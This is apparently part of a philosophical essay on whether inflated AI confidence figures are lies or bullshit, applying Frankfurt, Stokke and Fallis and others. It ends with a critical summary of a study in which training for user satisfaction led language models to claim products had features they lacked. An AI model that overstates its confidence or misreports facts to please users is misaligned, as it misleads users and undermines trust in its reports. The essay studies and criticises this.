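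Cova adds a separate definition of bullshitting, because people can bullshit without producing any bullshit. His examples are perfume advertisements that make no claims, and public figures who condemn wrongdoing in sound terms only to look good. On this definition, a person is bullshitting if she cares more about the general impression she makes than about the particular things her audience will come to believe, and knows that what she presents gives no good reason for that impression. A company that puts 95% beside everything to seem authoritative is bullshitting in this sense. The designers of the tuned display meet only part of the definition. They want the user to believe something particular, that this painting is Baroque, and they think she would usually be right to believe it. But they know that the figure they offer as a reason is not one they hold themselves.

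Cova's account of the harm bullshit does bears more directly on confidence numbers. He thinks bullshit gives people a satisfaction that lasts only as long as they don't look too closely, so it discourages them from looking and makes them resent anyone who does. It can therefore cause indifference to the truth as well as express it. Competition spreads it, even among people who dislike it. When everyone else's reference letters are full of praise, a professor would hurt her own student by writing a measured one, so she exaggerates too.

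Makers of AI advisers could easily fall into the same race. Participants in Fregosi and colleagues' puzzle study rated highly confident advice as more useful, whether or not the confidence was justified. If users choose products partly by how useful the advice seems, a company that shows an honest 70% will lose customers to one that shows 86%. The numbers could then rise even if everyone involved cares about the truth. Cova half-seriously suggests that people might fight bullshit by making it respectable to be boring, which here could mean making it respectable to show a plain 70%.

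### Carelessness about evidence

Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, keeps Frankfurt's focus on the speaker but replaces indifference to truth with carelessness about evidence. His example is a man who makes claims because his gut tells him they are true, and who is unmoved when experts contradict him. The man believes what he says and wants to be right, but Briciu counts his claims as bullshit because he ignores the evidence. Another example, from the philosopher Andreas Stokke, is Lisa, who is so excited about a fishing trip with friends that she declares the fishing at the lake outstanding, though she knows nothing about it. Stokke and Don Fallis had already moved in this direction by asking whether a speaker cares what her evidence suggests.

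Briciu goes further and drops indifference from the definition. On his account, people are bullshitting when they communicate something and are careless about the evidence for it, whatever their attitude. Carelessness here is a failure to look after something one ought to look after, and it doesn't require indifference. A person can care deeply about not passing on a virus and still forget to take precautions. Similarly, a parent who has done her own research on the internet and tells people that vaccines cause autism may care very much about evidence but be unable to tell good evidence from bad. Another example is an inventor who tours the United States lecturing on his system for beating the casinos, which he sincerely thinks is flawless but is full of silly mistakes.

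He connects this to the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational rule against saying things for which you lack adequate evidence. What counts as adequate depends on the subject and the setting. Someone who repeats a newspaper's account of a quarrel has adequate evidence, but someone who judges a scientific hypothesis has to meet the standards of that science. The linguist Marta Dynel would let each speaker decide what is adequate. Briciu rejects this because listeners expect a speaker to be reliable as well as sincere.

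Confidence numbers fit this rule closely. Briciu points out that listeners assume an unqualified statement rests on adequate evidence, and that speakers with weaker evidence should hedge with words like "perhaps" or "apparently". A percentage is a numerical hedge. When designers raise 70% to 86%, they weaken the hedge without any change in the evidence.

Yet it is hard to call these designers careless. They know that their calibrated estimate is 70%, and they collected thousands of records before fitting their formula, although the records were about how people react to advice. They went against the evidence about the adviser's chances of being right rather than neglecting it. Briciu discusses a similar case from Thomas Carson. A hostile administrator asks a lecturer whether his colleague is an atheist. The lecturer knows that he is, but replies that the colleague always went to church as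 a boy, which the lecturer knows is false. Carson calls the reply bullshit, but Briciu calls it a lie with a misleading implication. By the same reasoning, the 86% would be a lie.

Designers might object that they use the number to convey something else. Briciu's definition covers what a speaker implies as well as what she states. If designers who show 86% beside an answer are implying "you will do better to follow this advice", they have good evidence for that claim, at least for people like those they tested. The implied claim would then be neither careless nor false, and only the number itself would be open to criticism.

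A plain report may fare worse than a tuned one on Briciu's view. Suppose a company shows its network's probabilities exactly as they come out and sincerely wants them to be accurate, but has never checked them against outcomes. That may be good enough for a quiz about paintings, but if the network classifies images of blood cells that may be cancerous, medical standards require someone to check. A company that doesn't is bullshitting, however honest its intentions. Frankfurt's test would not count this as bullshit, because the company cares whether its numbers are accurate.

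A test for indifference to the truth would also miss a clinic that buys software with a tuned display and passes the 86% on to patients in good faith. *The Wrong of Bullshit* compares this to resale, and argues that bullshit is wrong only when it is negligent. A roofer who throws rubble into a busy street without looking is negligent whether she is lazy, ignorant or malicious, because a reasonable person would have looked. The clinic and the designers can be judged by the same standard. Vodrahalli and colleagues tested no clinicians, so a company that put their formula in front of doctors without further tests would be negligent. If careful tests show that the display helps the people who will see it, it is much harder to call the company negligent. That is a weakness of the approach as well as a strength, since the user still believes a figure that the designers do not.

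### Who answers for the number

Philosophers disagree about what indifference to the truth is and how it differs from lying. Zubia Landa (2025) starts from this disagreement in *On bullshit and lies*. She sorts examples of bullshit into a taxonomy and explains them through what she calls discursive responsibility, which usually leads speakers to care whether what they say is true. Liars have to take on this responsibility, while bullshitters are indifferent to it and get away with it because people show them a kind of tolerance. She suggests that this tolerance may depend on the context, how the speaker constructs the statement, and the speaker's social position.

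A percentage seems well suited to this sort of tolerance. It looks like a precise commitment, but no single wrong answer can refute it, so the company can tell any user who complains that it never promised more than 86%. Usually only the company has the long record of answers and outcomes that could show the figure to be wrong.

We can therefore check whether designers take responsibility for a number without knowing what they had in mind. Designers who publish how often their 86% answers turn out right, and who correct the display when the record disagrees, take responsibility for the number. They could not keep the tuned display for long, because the record would show that those answers were right only 70% of the time. Designers who show only that users decide better with the display than without it have also taken on a real responsibility. Zubia Landa's approach does not by itself settle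 whether that is enough, because the answer depends on what the screen is telling people. If the 86% is a claim about the adviser's chances of being right, the designers have taken responsibility for improving decisions, which they never claimed to do, but not for the accuracy of the claim they made.

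## Can the same number be both a lie and bullshit?

In a 2002 reply to Cohen, Frankfurt granted that a speaker can lie and bullshit at the same time. His example was advertising. He presumed that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring whether it is true, which makes their advertisements bullshit. But some also know something bad about the product and say what they know to be false. He wrote that these advertisers are "not merely bullshitting but telling lies as well".

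Philosophers read this concession differently. Gibbons, in *Bullshit in Politics Pays*, reads Frankfurt's original essay as treating lying and bullshit as mutually exclusive and finds the overlap only in his later work, while Briciu thinks the essay already allowed it. Others rule it out. Cova quotes a 2010 definition by Johnson under which someone who outright states something she believes is false is not bullshitting. Oddly, this means that an advertiser who writes a slogan without caring whether it is true would stop bullshitting as soon as he learned it was false, even if he kept printing it for the same reason.

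Gibbons describes two politicians. Jessie lies by inventing vicious rumours about her opponent James, which she believes are false, and spreading them. James bullshits by passing on rumours about Jessie without knowing or caring whether they are true. But Gibbons adds in a note that Jessie would arguably have spread rumours about James even if someone else had made them up and she didn't know whether they were true. In that case she may be "most fundamentally a bullshitter" who is also lying. Asking what a liar would have done if their beliefs had been different can therefore help show whether they are also bullshitting.

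### Indifference to a question

Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, return to their 2017 account of bullshit. On that account, people in a conversation are normally engaged in inquiry, which means they work together to find out how things are by sharing true information. The inquiry divides into smaller questions, such as when the bus leaves, which philosophers of language call the questions under discussion. They call what everyone in the conversation accepts the common ground.

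Stokke and Fallis define bullshitting relative to one of these questions. Someone bullshits when she offers an answer without caring whether her evidence suggests it is true or false. Whitcomb, in *Bullshit Questions*, gives a simpler version, in which bullshitting is trying to add things to the common ground without caring whether they are true answers to the question.

The 2017 account shifted the focus from truth to inquiry because of examples like one from Thomas Carson. A reporter asks a politician whether she would nominate Supreme Court judges who support *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion in the United States. She opposes abortion but doesn't want to lose voters, so she talks about the court's venerable history and the need for outstanding people, taking care to say nothing false. She is surely still bullshitting, and the 2017 account explains why, since she doesn't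 care whether the reporter's question gets an answer.

Cova thinks the 2017 definition counts too many people as bullshitters. His character Bob has a medical condition with very good and very bad days, and he is so tired of questions about it that he always says "fine" without thinking. By that definition Bob is bullshitting, which Cova finds strange. Like Bob, a flat display gives the same answer every time. But people seldom base a decision on Bob's "fine", whereas a user may well base one on a displayed 95%, which may be why Bob is easier to forgive.

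The designers of the painting adviser can take the question of the painting's period seriously and still be bullshitting about the adviser's chance of being right, because the definition of bullshit is relative to a question. Whether they are bullshitters as well as liars depends on whether we count ordinary lies as bullshit.

### Three liars

Stokke and Fallis use three characters to sort lies and bullshit. Jerry wants to stay at home and watch television, so when Ben invites him to dinner, he says he is having dinner with his mother. Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella. She knows he is going to Chicago and tells him it always rains there at that time of year, though she believes the opposite. The third character is a version of Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator who tells the story of George Washington chopping down a cherry tree, though she has researched his life and concluded that it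 never happened.

The orator is both lying and bullshitting. She is lying because she asserts something she believes is false, and bullshitting because she wants to look like a patriot and doesn't care whether anyone believes the story. Jerry and Louise are harder to classify because they do want people to believe them.

In a 2015 paper, Fallis concluded that ordinary liars like Jerry and Louise are also bullshitting. Neither lies for the sake of lying, as children might when they send a stranger the wrong way to the library for fun. Louise wants the money, Jerry wants a free evening without upsetting Ben, and the truth matters to them only as an obstacle. Jerry's kinder motive may set him apart morally, but it doesn't change how he speaks. If this is right, the 86% is both a lie and bullshit. But nearly every lie would then be bullshit too, so calling the number bullshit would add little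 to calling it a lie.

The 2017 account leads to the opposite conclusion, that neither Jerry nor Louise is bullshitting. Louise opens an inquiry into the weather in Chicago and wants it to end with Tom accepting a particular answer. She knows the answer is false, though that isn't why she wants him to accept it. The orator doesn't care which answers her audience accepts about Washington, and would say anything that made her look patriotic.

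The designers of the tuned display are like Louise if their number works because users accept it as an answer. They want users to take 86% as the adviser's chance of being right, so they are lying without bullshitting. If the number only nudges users, and a brighter colour would work just as well, the designers are closer to the orator. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran draws a similar line. According to Stokke and Fallis, he thinks people bullshit if their main goal doesn't involve the hearer believing them out of trust in their honesty, or if it does but they have no belief about whether what they say is true.

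It is not obvious which of these describes the tuned display. If the exaggeration only helps people absorb the real figure, as Vodrahalli and colleagues suggested, the designers may want the user to believe a figure close to 70%. They would then not want her to believe the 86%, so on the traditional definition they would not be lying.

Stokke's own definition of lying doesn't require an intention to deceive, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2018 book *Lying and Insincerity*. A speaker lies if she says something she believes is false and proposes to make it common ground. People can accept something for the purposes of a conversation or a decision without believing it, which is how Stokke explains lies that fool nobody. The designers show the user 86% for her to accept while she decides, so by this definition they lie even if they don't mind what she believes.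 The reviewer doubts that such lies are ever entirely free of an intention to deceive, but if that's right, the charge against the designers is stronger.

### A test for bullshitting liars

In 2025 Stokke and Fallis explored a position between these two, on which Louise is both lying and bullshitting and Jerry is only lying. They suggest that a bullshitter is not guided by the truth. They count a speaker as not guided by the truth if she would say the same thing for the same reasons whether she believed it to be true or false.

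The orator is clearly not guided by the truth. If she had believed the cherry-tree story, she would still have told it to look patriotic. Louise isn't either, because if she had thought it always rained in Chicago, she would still have said so to sell the umbrella. But if Jerry really had been going to his mother's, he would have said so because it was true. We could complain to Louise, "You're just saying that to sell the umbrella!", even if it did rain all the time. It would be odd to make a similar complaint to Jerry if his excuse were true. At most we could say that he would have lied if he had needed to.

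Stokke and Fallis add a qualification, since people rarely say things only because they are true. They also want to persuade, comfort or advise. Stokke and Fallis therefore look at whether a person's reasons for saying something are different when she believes it than when she does not.

The test has a weakness, which they partly acknowledge. If Louise had believed her claim about the rain, she too might have mentioned it because it was true, and been pleased that it also helped her sell an umbrella. They answer that she has no interest in informing Tom about the weather, but this is an assumption about Louise. In a note, they allow that Jerry would arguably be bullshitting too if his overriding aim were to avoid dinner at Ben's house. So whether each character is bullshitting depends on details about their motives that the stories leave out.

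Designers who tune a confidence number leave less to the imagination, because anyone can read their reason off the calculation.

### Testing the 86%

Stokke and Fallis wrote their test for people who either say a sentence or don't. They do not apply it to AI, and they might not accept extending it to confidence numbers, as this section does next.

To apply the test to the tuned display, suppose the estimate had been 86% instead of 70%, which would have made "86%" true. With α and β both set to 1, the formula turns odds of about 6 into odds of nearly 17, so the user would have seen about 94%. The designers would not have shown 86% if they had believed it. By the letter of the test, they have not failed to be guided by the truth, so it gives us no ground for calling them bullshitters as well as liars.

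In this respect the designers resemble the children who misdirect a stranger, who also wouldn't have said "two blocks that way" if they had believed it. But the children avoid the truth on purpose, while the designers choose 94% over 86% in this case only because it works better. With these settings the screen never shows the internal estimate, though nobody was aiming for that.

The result also depends on which claim we test. A user who sees 86% may remember only that the advice was at least 80% likely to be right. The formula shows 80% or more whenever the estimate is about 60% or higher. The designers believe that "at least 80%" is false when the estimate is 70% and true when it is 85%, but the screen gives the user that impression both times, for the same reason. The designers therefore literally fail the test on this claim, whereas a plain report would give the user that impression only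 when they believed it. It would be strange if whether a speaker counts as a bullshitter depended on how precisely the audience remembers a number.

It therefore seems better to look at the designers' reasons than at the exact figure, and they choose every number for its effect. If users had made their best decisions when they saw the plain estimate, the fitting would have left it alone and the screen would have shown 70%, but the designers would still have chosen that number for its effect. Stokke and Fallis say that when an orator happens to believe her story, her statement is only accidentally truthful, and the same would be true of that 70%. On this reading, the 86% is both a lie and bullshit.

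A defender of the designers can object that "its effect" describes their reason too crudely. They show 86% because it is the most useful figure for an answer that has a 70% chance of being right. That reason depends on the estimate, since it would not have applied if the estimate had been 86%. Stokke and Fallis say that most ordinary lies aren't bullshit because the liar's motivation would not have applied if she had believed what she said. By this reasoning the designers are like Jerry.

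The objection has some force, because the estimate affects what the designers show, while the weather doesn't affect what Louise says. But in some situation Jerry would say he was having dinner with his mother because it was true, whereas the designers would never show a number because it was the right one, whatever the estimate. So "both" seems better supported than "lie", though this depends on taking the reasons in the test more seriously than its wording. Someone who insists on the wording can fairly say that the 86% is just a lie.

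### How likely, or how much to lean on it?

All of this assumes that the user reads the number as an answer to "How likely is this to be right?" She might instead read it as an answer to "How much should I rely on this?" In that case, the designers' experiments are evidence for their answer, and they would have shown 80% if the evidence had favoured it. They believe their answer and are guided by the truth in giving it, so the 86% would be neither a lie nor bullshit.

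The defence is weaker than it looks, because how much someone should rely on advice depends on what she is deciding. Suppose the user can buy the painting for $800 and resell it for $1,000 if it is Baroque but for nothing if it is Renaissance. At an 86% chance of Baroque, she can expect $860 on average and should buy. At 70%, she can expect $700 and should not. The designers chose 86% to help people name the right period, but it would cost this user money.

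Even for naming the period, 86% leads to the right amount of reliance only in someone who discounts the figure. In the invented example of the user who leans towards Renaissance, the 86% left her 75% sure of Baroque if she reacted to it. Someone who took the figure at face value would end up 86% sure, which is too sure. So the designers have answered a third question that no user is asking, "Which figure will make a typical person rely on this about the right amount?"

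The way designers label the number can influence which question users have in mind. "86% likely to be Baroque" answers the question about likelihood. "Strength of recommendation: 86 out of 100" is closer to advice about reliance. "Confidence: 86%" could be either, though the working assumption has been that users read it as the system's estimate.

Stokke distinguishes lying from misleading. According to the Notre Dame review, a speaker who only implies something can take it back without contradicting herself. For example, someone who avoids a party invitation by saying "I have to work" can add that she might come anyway. "This is 86% likely to be Baroque, but the chance is 70%" is a contradiction, so designers who show only the first half are stating something they believe false. "Strength of recommendation: 86 out of 100, chance of being right: 70%" is not a contradiction, so if designers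 show only the strength and users conclude that the chance is 86%, the designers have misled them without lying.

They could still be bullshitting, because people can add things to the common ground by implication as well as by assertion. In Whitcomb's example, someone says that a student named Billy is good at philosophy, and after a long pause a teacher replies that Billy's writings have had good penmanship. The teacher implies that Billy is bad at philosophy. If she doesn't care whether that is true, her remark is bullshit by implication, even if she cares whether what she said about his penmanship is true. Designers who choose a vague label without caring what chance users infer from it are also bullshitting by implication, even though changing the label can keep them from lying.

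### Verdicts on the four displays

The verdicts below assume that the designers are the speakers and that they believe the internal estimate. The verdicts also rely on the reading of Stokke and Fallis's test in which the reasons for choosing a number matter.

| Display | If the user asks "How likely is this to be right?" | If the user asks "How much should I lean on this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report | Neither | Neither |
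| Tuned display | Both | Neither, for the kind of decision the designers tested |
| Flat display | Bullshit, and usually also a lie | Bullshit, unless the designers have evidence that users should lean equally on every answer |
| Deliberate false report | A lie, and sometimes also bullshit | Insincere advice |

The plain report can be bullshit in one case. A company that adopted it only because people made the best decisions with it would be telling the truth, but by the test it would still be bullshitting. An outsider could not tell this company from one that cares about accuracy until new experiments favoured a different display and the company switched to it.

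The flat display is the clearest case of bullshit. It shows the user 95% whether the estimate is 95% or 60%, because 95% persuades, so it meets Stokke and Fallis's test exactly. It is usually also a lie. Designers who know that the adviser is right about nine times in ten, and is sometimes nearly undecided, must believe that most of these figures are false, like the orator who knows that the cherry-tree story is a myth. When the estimate happens to be 95%, the display is truthful by accident but still bullshit.

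Designers who never look at the estimates may have no belief about a particular answer. In that case, they are not lying about it under the traditional definition, but they are under Shiffrin's looser one.

A deliberate false report is a lie by definition, and the test determines whether it is also bullshit. Suppose a company shows 55% instead of its 90% estimate to stop users from following a particular recommendation. It normally shows its estimates and would have shown 55% if that had been the estimate, so, like Jerry, it is only lying. Another company shows 55% beside all of a competitor's products, whatever the estimates. It is also bullshitting, because it would show 55% for the same reason even where that figure was accurate.

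It is harder to show that the number is a lie if it is a recommendation about how much to rely on the answer. Stokke thinks only declarative statements can be lies, so "don't lean on this" cannot be one, although it is insincere if the speaker thinks you should lean on it. The company that shows 55% could therefore say it was only giving advice. But a user who lost money by ignoring a correct answer would have good reason to think that distinction doesn't matter.

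## What do analyses of language models as bullshitters add?

The verdicts on the four displays treat the designers as the speakers. That is easy to accept when the designers wrote the formula that turns 70 into 86, but harder with a chatbot, because nobody at the company picks the words "I'm 90% sure this is Baroque." Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many writers have called chatbots bullshitters, and philosophers have argued about whether the word fits something that may have no mind.

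### Why bullshit, and not lies or hallucinations

Most of the debate responds to a 2024 paper in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* by three University of Glasgow philosophers, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. Its abstract, reprinted in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calls language models "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs".

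Analyses of language models as bullshitters start from how the programs work. A language model calculates which words are likely to follow a given text, adds one of them, and repeats. The likely words often make a true statement. For example, Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff, points out that people write far more often that the capital of France is Paris than that it is Berlin. But Hicks, Humphries and Slater hold that nothing in the procedure aims at truth. Human bullshitters also say many true things, because truth is convincing.

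The three philosophers reject "lie" because a liar needs some idea of the truth to lead people away from it. They reject "hallucination", the industry's usual word for confident errors, because it implies that a normally reliable connection to the world has briefly failed. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they describe a man who sees a dagger that is not there. His eyesight is almost always reliable, so seeing the dagger is a lapse. They argue that ChatGPT has no such connection, because it does the same thing whether it is right or wrong.

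They then divide bullshit into two kinds, which Wyatt presents side by side in *Output first*, a set of lecture slides on the debate. Soft bullshit is produced with indifference to truth, but without the intention to mislead the audience about what the producer is up to. Hard bullshit adds that intention.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater can call ChatGPT a soft bullshitter without deciding whether it has a mind. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it has intentions, they come from a design meant to produce convincing text, so they are not intentions to tell the truth either.

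Hard bullshit also requires someone who intends to mislead. That could be the user, such as a student who hands in a generated essay as his own, or it could be the program. The program's function is to pass for an ordinary partner in conversation, and the three philosophers argue that training shaped that function much as breeding shapes an animal. They also draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe aims to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. They admit that this argument depends on disputed views about the mind.

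The distinction between hard and soft bullshit is also useful for confidence displays. If the painting adviser's 86% is bullshit, it is the hard kind, because the designers rely on users taking it for an estimate. If the display included an honest notice, the number would at most be soft bullshit.

### Whose indifference?

The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu had used the word a year earlier in *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023), an opinion piece in the online science magazine Undark. They also object that "hallucination" implies a malfunction, when a chatbot that gives the population of Mars as 2.5 billion is working as designed. They concede that bullshitting seems to require an intent that AI lacks, but they think the intent can come from its creators. In their view, algorithms bullshit when their creators design them to impress or persuade people without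 taking care to maximize truth or consistency. Language Log calls this "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy".

Bergstrom and Ogbunu's view suits confidence displays better than chatbots. We can see from the fitting calculation what the designers of the tuned display wanted. A chatbot's developers may sincerely want it to tell the truth and still end up with one that makes things up. Bergstrom and Ogbunu could call those developers careless, but they would then be using something like the negligence standard, under which intentions hardly matter.

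Other critics think the word "bullshit" should not be applied to programs. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on Springer Nature's website for researchers, calls this a category mistake, like saying that a mathematical function is indifferent to its output. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, group "bullshitting" with "hallucination" and "confabulation" as mental metaphors, and argue that none of them helps us understand why chatbots get facts wrong. These objections are reasonable for programs, but they don't apply to the designers of the painting adviser, who have minds and chose the formula.

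Fisher takes a position in between. She grants that a mindless thing can be indifferent, in the thin sense that it has no attitude to the truth. But bullshitters also have to say something, and saying something normally takes intentions. Wind that makes a "shhh" sound in the trees is not telling anyone to be quiet. If a language model is like the wind, it doesn't say anything, so it cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

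She therefore rewrites the definition so that it doesn't require a mind. A system bullshits if it makes a claim in response to a factual question without first assessing whether the claim is true. Language models differ from the wind because people built them to answer questions with meaningful sentences. Under this definition, language models can bullshit but don't necessarily do so.

Fisher's evidence that they need not is slight. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it produced a detailed story, with photographers and a good-natured smile. In November it answered the same question by saying there was no record of any such event. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers. Two conversations cannot establish that, but they illustrate the kind of change that would matter under her definition.

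### Judging what comes out

Gunkel and Coghlan, who replied in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2025, want to judge only the text, not the speaker. Wyatt sets out their three reasons. First, developers now train many models to be correct, and these models appear to follow the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. Second, the comparison with human bullshitters is doubtful, because a human bullshitter could care about the truth and it is unclear whether a program could. Third, if the process is what makes something bullshit, everything a language model produces is bullshit, including its good answers.

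Wyatt illustrates the last point with two cases. When asked for five recent articles on a theory of truth, ChatGPT lists five that do not exist. Claude, another chatbot, reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that the author had missed. Most people would call only the list bullshit, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to apply the word to both.

Cova defines bullshit as something that looks like an interesting contribution to an inquiry but turns out to be much less interesting. Wyatt simplifies this definition, counting an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry as bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. The invented articles further none of these aims, so they are bullshit by Wyatt's definition.

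The definition is surprisingly lenient when applied to confidence numbers. The 86% helps users name the right period and see that this advice is stronger than advice marked 80%. It therefore furthers two aims of the user's inquiry and is not bullshit. Even a flat 95% is not bullshit if the adviser is good, because it persuades people to follow good advice. Wyatt's test thus depends on whether the number was useful, which the number's designers already knew. Under this test, the number's falsity matters only if it leaves the user no better off in any respect.

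Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, also in *Ethics and Information Technology*, argues that the earlier replies do not fully engage with Hicks, Humphries and Slater's argument on its own terms. He includes Fisher's reply, Gunkel and Coghlan's, and Tigard's (2025) *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, which offers a guide to when calling bullshit on an AI program is a good idea. Routledge thinks the Frankfurtian critique has implausible implications and is inconsistent with its own aims. He also presents evidence that talk of bullshit in education undermines efforts to reduce the harm from these tools.

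He relies mainly on the philosophy of functions, which bears directly on the claim that a chatbot's function is to pass for a person. He draws in part on the philosopher Larry Wright, who proposed in 1973 that, roughly, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Wright's idea is easier to apply to a confidence number than to a chatbot. A calibrated estimate is there because it matches how often the adviser is right, while the tuned figure is there because people decide better when they see it. If function is what matters, the two numbers differ even when both are 70%.

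### When there is an estimate to depart from

Hicks, Humphries and Slater base their argument on a program that predicts words. The painting adviser works differently if it is a classifier, a program that assigns each picture a probability of being Baroque. Its developers train it on pictures whose period they know, penalizing it when its probabilities are far from the right answers, and can then calibrate it. Such a system represents the world at least some of the time. When it classifies a Renaissance painting as Baroque, it resembles the man with the dagger, whose reliable faculty has failed him once.

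The argument from how language models work therefore doesn't apply to displays that simply report a calibrated estimate. Any indifference to truth in the other displays comes from designers replacing the estimate with something else. Unlike a chatbot's developers, these designers had an accurate figure and chose not to show it, which makes their conduct harder to excuse.

On Fisher's definition, a plain report isn't bullshit, because it has gone through an assessment, whereas a flat 95% is, because the system issues it whatever the picture. The tuned 86% is harder to classify. The system has assessed the adviser's chance of being right at 70%, which amounts to finding that 86% is wrong, and a claim that has failed an assessment is closer to a lie than to bullshit. But no step in the calculation compares the 86% with anything, so someone could fairly deny that the 86% itself was assessed.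 The earlier test from Stokke and Fallis, applied to the designers' reasons, classed it as both a lie and bullshit, and Fisher's definition does not give a strong reason to change that.

The contrast between classifiers and language models may also be too sharp. Experiments could test whether language models have something like estimates of their own. If they do, their false claims can differ from those estimates just as the 86% differs from the 70%.

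### The Bullshit Index

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton and Berkeley, treats AI systems as agents and examines which outcomes a system in effect pursues and what it in effect believes. It rejects the view that only the designers' intent matters.

Their Bullshit Index uses two numbers for each statement. The first is the model's internal belief p. The researchers measure it by asking the model a multiple-choice question, such as whether a product has a certain feature, and reading off the probability that the model assigns to "yes". The second is the explicit claim y, which is 1 if the model tells the customer that the statement is true and 0 if it says that the statement is false. A separate language model classifies the reply to the customer.

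The index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between belief and claim:

r = (m₁ − m₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here m₁ is the average belief when the model claims "true", m₀ is the average when it claims "false", σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of "true" claims. An index near 0 means the claims depend closely on the beliefs, and an index near 1 means the two are nearly unrelated.

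Suppose a customer asks about four vacuum cleaners, and the assistant's internal confidence that each has the right filter is 90%, 80%, 30% and 20%. The table shows five ways it might answer.

| Claims about the four products, in that order | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| yes, yes, yes, no | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| yes, no, no, yes | 0 | 1 |
| no, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |
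| yes, yes, yes, yes | undefined | undefined |

An assistant that always asserts the opposite of what it believes has as low an index as an honest one, which fits Frankfurt's view of the liar. The sign of r distinguishes the two. The index also separates honest mistakes from bullshit, because a model that sincerely reports its beliefs has a low index even if many of them are wrong.

The second row shows a weakness in the index. That assistant's answers depend entirely on its beliefs, but it says "yes" to anything it thinks is at least 30% likely. This is exaggeration, yet the index rises as if the assistant cared less about the truth. The formula also fails for the most indifferent speaker, the assistant in the last row that says "yes" to everything, because it has no "no" claims to average.

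### What training for satisfaction did

The main experiment uses a virtual shop. A customer sees three products with their prices and asks which has a particular feature. The assistant can also see a list of the products' features. For each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers varied whether the list showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or left this unknown. They chose the cheapest product because a customer would be happiest to hear that it has the feature, which gives the assistant the strongest incentive to claim that it does.

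They ran the scenarios with two Meta language models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table gives the percentage of replies claiming that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's list showed | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
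| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

In one example, a customer wants a microwave with a quick-start button, but the list does not show whether the cheapest microwave has one. Before the training, the assistant pointed this out and recommended a more expensive one. Afterwards, it said that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest.

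The middle and bottom rows correspond to the two charges against a confidence number, that it is bullshit and that it is a lie. An assistant that claims a feature when it has no information is doing what Frankfurt's bullshitter does, while one that claims a feature despite contrary information on its list is doing something much closer to lying. The same training increased both kinds of claim.

The experiment also comes close to Stokke and Fallis's test of whether a speaker would say the same thing either way, since the researchers changed only the information about one feature of the scenario. After the training, Llama-3-8b made the positive claim 97.8% of the time when it was true and 67.9% of the time when it was false, so in about two thirds of the scenarios it would have said "yes" either way. Before the training, it would have done so in at most 12%.

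The index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The models' internal beliefs seem to have survived, because they did not become more confused to match the claims when the researchers asked the multiple-choice question directly. The researchers conclude that the model still tracks the truth but becomes "uncommitted to reporting" it. If so, language models do have something to be honest or dishonest about, at least for simple facts they have just been given. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would probably answer that a probability attached to a reply is not a belief. *Machine Bullshit* concedes that these probabilities may not capture everything about a model's uncertainty.

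It is less clear that the training made the models indifferent to the truth. Even afterward, they claimed the feature most often when it was present, less often when the list left it open, and least often when it was absent. The second row of the vacuum-cleaner table shows the same pattern, as does a tuned display, where the number is too high but still rises with the estimate. Some of the rise in the index may therefore come from exaggeration.

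The training did raise satisfaction ratings, as intended. More than 80% of the replies received the top rating, an increase of 48% over the untrained models. But customers bought worse products when the assistant misled them with true statements, which the researchers call paltering. Mary's remark about Valentino's illness is a human example. On the researchers' scale of how well purchases turned out, paltering lowered the customer's score by 0.49 before the training and by 0.89 after it.

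### How far to trust the measurements

The two trained models were small and already old when the study appeared, and the researchers trained them only for immediate satisfaction. Companies that train commercial models usually reward several qualities, including accuracy. The experiment shows what happens when only satisfaction is rewarded, so it would be rash to infer from it how much any present-day chatbot exaggerates.

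*Machine Bullshit* also reports an index for two commercial OpenAI models, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. These figures would mean almost total indifference, but the correlations printed beside them are −0.48 and −0.13, which would give 0.52 and 0.87 by the paper's formula. The reported figures fit if the true correlations are a tenth as large, so the likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point.

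The second problem is that the researchers used only scenarios in which the product had a known flaw, and counted a claim as "true" when the assistant disclosed the flaw. A perfectly honest assistant would disclose it every time, so its claims would never vary, and neither the correlation between its beliefs and claims nor the index could be calculated. When every scenario contains a flaw that the assistant can read about, its beliefs also vary little, so we should expect a weak correlation even from a fairly honest model.

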